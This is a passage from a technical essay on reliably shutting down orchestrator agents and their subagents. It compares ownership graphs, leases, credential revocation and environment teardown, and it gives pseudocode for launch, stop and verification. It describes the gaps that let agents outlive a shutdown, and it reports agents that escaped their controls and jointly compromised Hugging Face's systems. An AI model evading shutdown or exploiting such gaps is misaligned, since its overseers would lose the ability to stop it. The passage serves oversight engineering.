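Khan also ran the test on Temporal, which many developers would choose for its reliability. A tool that never contacted the server finished its work after the cancellation. The same tool stopped in time when it sent regular heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellations through them.

None of this shows that the problem happens often. Each of Khan's tests left behind one action that was already under way, which is much less than a subagent running for a day. People who file bug reports are not a representative sample of users, and vendors may fix the bugs.

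But many subagents keep running by design. Remote jobs continue when the laptop closes, and OpenClaw's subagents continue when their parent finishes. A low rate of orphaned subagents would also matter on a large platform. If users stopped 10,000 orchestrators a day and one stop in 200 left a subagent running, that would create 50 orphans a day.

### Premise 2: the person stopping it wants the work to end

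Someone who stops O because its agents are deleting files wants C and T to stop too. OpenAI's emergency procedure also defaults to stopping when there is doubt. OpenAI revised it after AI agents escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, which is long enough for an agent that sends one request every second to send 1,800.

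An ordinary cancellation is different because C may be minutes from completing something a customer is waiting for, or another team may already rely on a job that T has started. Ending such work wastes money and may break a promise. Defaults differ between platforms even when an orchestrator finishes normally. OpenClaw lets the subagents continue, while Temporal terminates them.

This is a good objection to ending everything automatically, but users also need the graph to stop agents selectively. To keep C and end R, the user has to know that both exist. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) adds that if a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. The platform can arrange that only if it knows which services depend on the agent.

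A reasonable default is to end everything that works only for O when O is explicitly stopped, but to let subagents complete their current tasks within a time limit when O finishes normally.

### Premise 3: nobody can find the work without a launch record

The process table no longer linked Cursor's leftover test runs to their owner, and SynapseAI's command-line search can't distinguish one session's agents from another's. Both methods try to identify a process's owner after the link between them is gone.

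Investigators could try to reconstruct the link from logs. If the logs include every launch and a unique identifier for each agent, they contain the same information as a launch record but take longer to search. Otherwise, investigators have to guess the link. Lu warns that a shutdown based on incomplete records may interrupt unrelated tasks.

Agents' names can hold the record, so it doesn't need a separate database. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, puts a child's name under its parent's, so a parent can list all its descendants by searching for one prefix. T's name might be `O/C/T`. This is compact, but one name can't show that S works for both O and P. If the user moved C to a new orchestrator, the platform would have to rename C and T or leave them with misleading names.

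A more serious objection is that the platform doesn't need to find the work if it can destroy the whole environment the work runs in. Destroying the environment stops the work in some cases, but not for T or S, as the comparison below shows.

### Premise 4: the platform can record every launch

This premise is false as stated. C can start a program from a shell, add an entry to a scheduler, or ask another company's service to run an agent. The platform detects none of these unless it controls the route C uses.

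How much an agent platform can control depends on who runs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. A single organisation can reach every agent in its own system. When several organisations share an environment, none can reach every agent, and each depends on agreed rules. On the open internet, there is no central authority.

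Within one organisation, the platform can cover nearly everything an agent starts. L3M starts a child only through its own control program, which refuses any request that exceeds the parent's permissions rather than reducing it to what is allowed. Shells need a different approach, because recording every command would be impractical. If C runs in its own container, anything it starts from a shell normally stays there, and the platform can stop all of it along with C.

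A platform may still record agents that an unrecorded agent starts. Suppose C starts T from a shell on an outside machine, and T then asks the platform for a helper. T has no credentials of its own, so it would have to use C's, and the platform would record the helper as C's. Stopping C would then stop the helper but leave T running.

The premise should therefore be that the platform can record every launch that needs its credentials, machines or money. The graph cannot cover an agent that needs none of these.

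### Premise 5: following the record ends the work

An agent's process can keep running after its record is gone, and its messages and scheduled jobs can remain active after the process ends. A complete shutdown therefore requires much more than deleting the record and ending the process. Zhu and Wang's protocol, for example, uses fences at every service.

Stopping an agent can even start new work. Lu describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. If C had set up such a program, killing C would launch the task, so the platform has to disable the trigger first.

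An ownership graph lists what to stop and check, but other mechanisms have to do the stopping. Khan built one that routes every action through a gate outside the agent framework, which rejects actions that arrive after a cancellation. The gate blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't block actions that bypass it.

### What published guidance recommends

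Reid and colleagues wrote their report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, and it describes this problem directly. A supervisor is terminated and its subagents continue "running invisibly and ungoverned". They recommend three controls:

- Recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same.
- A time limit on each agent, so that orphans eventually stop.
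- Platform-wide limits on the number of subagents, their rate of requests and their use of resources.

Like the old Kubernetes reaper, the first control relies on the program that is stopping. A crashed orchestrator can't send a signal, and a misbehaving one may not. The other two controls still work in those cases, but they only limit the damage.

Lu gives the job to a controller outside the agents. The environment records all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved, and agents can't modify this record. The controller uses it to cancel tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Lu puts this check last so that it doesn't delay an urgent stop.

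Lu's proposal is the better model for an agent platform, though Lu reports no experiment to support it. Lu also wrote it for tests of AI systems, where one team controls the whole environment. Keeping complete records would be harder on a public platform.

The Berkeley profile, a set of risk-management standards for AI agents from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, is less specific about subagents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises the profile as recommending automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a risk threshold, with a manual method as a last resort. The profile also advises organisations to decide in advance when a partial shutdown is enough and to prevent agents from circumventing a shutdown. It suggests using identifiers to trace an agent's interactions.

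Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the profile for treating shutdown as the termination of a single entity. An agent may already have delegated tasks and handed out access keys, and "Killing the parent does not recall the children." The criticism is fair, but the proposed remedy doesn't fully answer it, because none of its four controls, as the review describes them, identifies the children. The controls are a kill switch, a way to isolate the agent and reverse its changes, protection for messages between agents, and limits on spending and frequency.

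Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) suggests making agents interruptible with kill switches for tasks, sessions and whole systems, all outside the agents' control. It separately suggests unique identifiers and logs of who delegated to whom, so that actions can be traced. A platform would have to connect the kill switches to the logs, so that the kill switch for O's task uses the delegation log to find C and T.

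*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which withdrawing a parent agent's authority also stops its descendants. The control software marks all the descendants invalid and notifies the programs running them. Those programs stop new work, cancel or contain current actions, and report any descendants they can't reach. If this process exceeds a preset time limit, a person takes over.

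### Alternative 1: destroying the environment

If O's whole task runs in one virtual machine or Kubernetes namespace, the platform can destroy that environment without listing its contents. This also ends programs that agents started from a shell. When a user deletes a namespace, Kubernetes deletes everything in it, including objects whose owner references are missing or wrong.

In the example, destroying O's machine ends O, R and C, and deletes any of C's files that aren't stored elsewhere. T keeps running on its cloud machine. If S runs on O's machine, S ends too, and P's work fails.

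The platform could move S elsewhere and treat T's cloud machine as part of O's environment. But when C rents that machine, the platform would then have to create a one-level ownership record linking it to O's task.

The order of deletion also matters. Kubernetes could delete a namespace's network policies before its Pods, which let a malicious or compromised Pod briefly make connections that the policies had blocked (CVE-2024-7598). When Kubernetes published the flaw in March 2025, it affected every version since 1.3, and none had a fix. Administrators could avoid the problem by manually deleting the Pods before the namespace.

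The fix by cici37 and thockin makes Kubernetes delete the Pods first and wait until they have stopped or their records are gone before it deletes anything else. Kubernetes 1.33 did this by default. The plan for older supported versions was to include the fix but leave it switched off. cici37 and thockin decided against relying on finalizers, the workaround in the advisory, because every user would need an extra controller and the workaround would protect only network policies.

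The new order can cause a deadlock. If a Pod has a finalizer that waits for another object to be deleted, the Pod can't be removed, because Kubernetes won't delete that object until the Pod is gone. Somebody then has to remove the finalizer or force the deletion. The fix also doesn't cover resources outside the cluster, so it wouldn't affect T's reservation with the payment company.

Still, one simple rule about order closed the gap without a full map of which objects depend on which.

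### Alternative 2: expiry times that need renewal

A lease lets an agent run for a limited time, and the agent has to stop if nobody renews it. *AWCP* (2026), a protocol for giving a remote agent access to a workspace, uses such leases. The side that delegates the task enforces the lease, and the task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or expired.

Leases handle crashes well because nobody has to decide whether O is dead. If O stops renewing its subagents' leases, the leases expire and the subagents stop. Leases also suit S, which continues for as long as P renews S's lease.

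The main disadvantage is delay, which can add up across levels. Suppose every lease lasts 10 minutes, O renews C's, and C renews T's. If the user stops O just after it has renewed C's lease, C can run for almost 10 more minutes. C can renew T's lease just before its own expires, so T may run for almost 20. An agent five levels below O could run for almost 50.

AOS prevents this with a rule that a delegated lifetime normally can't exceed the parent's. Under that rule, T's lease couldn't end later than C's, and everything below O would stop within 10 minutes.

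Shorter leases reduce the delay but make it more likely that a brief network failure ends useful work. They also need more messages. A thousand agents need at least 100 renewals a minute with 10-minute leases, and 100 a second with 10-second leases. Something other than the agent has to enforce the deadline, since an agent that could renew its own lease might never stop.

### Alternative 3: revoking credentials

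The platform can also leave the agents running and withdraw their access. If services check C's and T's tokens on every request, the next request from either agent will fail. This works even for an agent the platform never recorded, if it uses one of the withdrawn tokens.

However, T's process continues and the cloud machine still costs money. A service may finish a job it has already accepted, and a second token that T created may still work. Reid and colleagues note that withdrawing a permission in the middle of a long task has to interrupt the agents, so it isn't enough to check permissions when the task begins.

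If O and P gave S the same token, withdrawing it would also interrupt P's work. *VERA* (2026), a method for withdrawing authority that agents have passed to one another, calculates which agents should lose it:

```
S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)
```

Here S is the set of agents that lose their authority, not the indexing agent. G is the graph of delegations, R is the set of links to remove, and `reach` gives all the agents authority can reach through the graph. The backslash means "without", so the formula selects the agents that were reachable before the removal but aren't afterwards.

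Suppose the user and the colleague are the two sources of authority, and the user withdraws the link to O. O, R, C and T then lose their authority, while P and the indexing agent keep theirs. The Kubernetes rule for objects with several owners gives the same result.

If C and T own each other by mistake, Kubernetes would keep both because each still has an existing owner, but the formula would select both because no path from the user or the colleague leads to them. Work that needs both O and P requires a different calculation.

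Precise revocation therefore needs a graph as well. Without one, the platform can only withdraw tokens it already associates with O.

| Method | O, R and C | T | S | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy O's machine | End at once; C's unsaved work is lost | Continues | Ends if it is on the same machine | Misses remote work |
| Leases | End when their time runs out | Ends when its time runs out | Continues while P renews | Delay, and wrongful stops when the network fails |
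| Revoke credentials | Run without access | Runs without access; accepted jobs may continue | Keeps P's access if the tokens are separate | Leaves processes running |
| Ownership graph | End together | Ends if it has a record | Continues for P | Misses unrecorded work |

Containers, leases, and revocation work better as additions to the ownership graph than as replacements for it. Stopping a container ends local programs that the graph doesn't record, leases stop agents that have lost contact, and revocation limits what an agent can do before its process ends.

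### A minimal design

The platform keeps one record for each agent:

```
uid            never reused
launched_by    the agent or user that requested the launch; never changes
owners         UIDs of the agents it works for; empty if a user launched it
machine        where it runs
permissions    its credentials, network limits and budget
outside_work   requests, schedules, tokens and triggers it created elsewhere
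state          open, stopping or ended
deadline       when a stop becomes overdue
```

Agents can't write to these records. Each agent runs in its own container, and each machine has a supervisor. The supervisor starts and kills containers on the platform's orders and enforces the 10-minute limit on lost contact. Once it receives an order to kill the agent with a given UID, it refuses any later order to start that agent.

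The launch procedure stores the record before anything runs:

```
launch(caller, machine, permissions):
  in one transaction:
    if caller.state is not open: refuse
    if permissions exceed caller.permissions: refuse
    if the project has reached its limit on agents: refuse
    store a new record a:
      launched_by = caller.uid
      owners = {caller.uid}
      state = open
  order machine to start a.uid
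```

The platform identifies the caller from its credentials. When a user launches O, the procedure skips the first two checks and leaves `owners` empty. Before C uses an outside service, the platform adds an entry to C's `outside_work`.

The stop procedure marks the whole tree before it waits for anything to end:

```
stop(target):
  todo = [target]
  marked = []
  while todo is not empty:
    take a from todo
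    in one transaction:
      if a.state is not open: skip a
      if a is not target and a has an open owner: skip a
      a.state = stopping
      a.deadline = now + 1 minute
      add every record that lists a.uid as an owner to todo
    add a to marked
  for every a in marked, at the same time: end(a)

end(a):
  disable triggers in a.outside_work, waiting at most 5 seconds
  withdraw a's credentials
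  order a.machine to kill a.uid
  cancel everything else in a.outside_work
```

The five-second limit is a compromise between two risks. A trigger could start new work when the agent is terminated, and a service that doesn't reply could keep a dangerous agent running.

The check procedure belongs in a separate program, in line with Lu's independent verifier. It gets its evidence from the machines and services directly and doesn't rely on the stop procedure's own log:

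```
check():                          # every 10 seconds
  for every record a:
    if a is open, has owners, and none of them is open:
      stop(a)
    if a is stopping:
      if a.machine has accepted the kill order and shows no process,
         and every item in a.outside_work is confirmed closed:
        lift a's network limits
        a.state = ended
      else:
        end(a)
        if now is after a.deadline: alert a person
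  for every container without an open or stopping record:
    alert a person
```

If the stop procedure crashes after marking O, the check still stops C because C no longer has an open owner. The one-minute alert is modeled on AOS, where a person takes over when a revocation is overdue. Network limits stay in place until the agent has ended, which avoids the flaw in CVE-2024-7598.

Suppose the user stops O while T's cloud machine is out of contact:

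| Time | O | R | C | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | open | open | open | open | open |
| After marking | stopping | stopping | stopping | stopping | open |
| 10 seconds | ended | ended | ended | stopping | open |
| 1 minute | ended | ended | ended | stopping; a person receives an alert | open |
| 4 minutes | ended | ended | ended | ended | open |

C may try to launch a second tester after the first step, but the platform refuses because C's record is no longer open. T's machine reconnects after four minutes and receives the kill order. The scheduler confirms removing T's nightly job. If the machine had stayed out of contact, its supervisor would have killed T after 10 minutes. The screen should show "stopped" only when all four records have ended.

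S stays open because P owns it too. O's unfinished search is in O's `outside_work`, so the platform sends S a request to cancel it. Under this design, the platform can't make S end the helper it launched for that search. Separate sessions for O and P would solve this.

If the user has already moved C to a new orchestrator, the procedure skips C and never reaches T. Any change to `owners` must pass the check for circular ownership.

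When O finishes normally, its record should stay open until its subagents finish or a time limit passes. Otherwise the next check would stop the subagents.

L3M has two features that would strengthen the design. It treats the right to launch as a permission with three levels: no children, children that end when the call that started them returns, and persistent children. R probably needs no children, and C could manage with the middle level if it waits for T. L3M also requires a parent to lend each child part of its budget, which returns to the parent when the child ends. If the user gives O $20 and every expense counts against that budget, the whole tree can spend at most $20, even if the stop fails.

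### What the design costs

An ownership graph needs little storage. The largest tree that OpenClaw's default limits allow has 3,905 descendants, and at 1 KB each their records would take up about 4 MB. The extra transaction should hardly slow a launch either. Khan's gate handled about 12,000 requests a second when it saved each one to disk, and launches are much rarer than ordinary actions.

The checks take more resources. Querying 3,905 agents individually every 10 seconds would take about 390 queries a second. The platform could reduce this by having each machine report on all its agents at once.

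Most of the engineering work would probably go into `outside_work`, because the platform needs a connection to each service that can record, cancel and check what an agent has done there. Many services can't confirm that something has stopped, so some records will remain in the stopping state and people will receive alerts they can do little about. If too many of these alerts arrive, people may start to ignore them. The platform could reduce the problem by restricting agents that handle money or customer data to services that can confirm a stop.

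The platform also becomes a single point of failure. If its database is unavailable, nobody can launch an agent, and an outage of more than 10 minutes would make the supervisors kill every running agent. A longer limit would reduce that risk but let a lost agent run for longer. A wrong entry in `owners` can also stop the wrong agent, and an attacker who can write to the records can stop other people's work.

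The records show what each user's agents did, when and for whom. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile acknowledges that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance. The stop procedure needs only identifiers, locations and links, so the platform can leave conversation content out of these records and delete most of each record some time after the agent ends.

For some products, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of an ownership graph. If all the subagents are threads in one process, as in Hermes, ending the process ends them too, and a graph adds little beyond a list of what they did outside it. The graph becomes worthwhile when subagents run on other machines, survive restarts or launch agents of their own. T runs on another machine, and O may not know that T exists.
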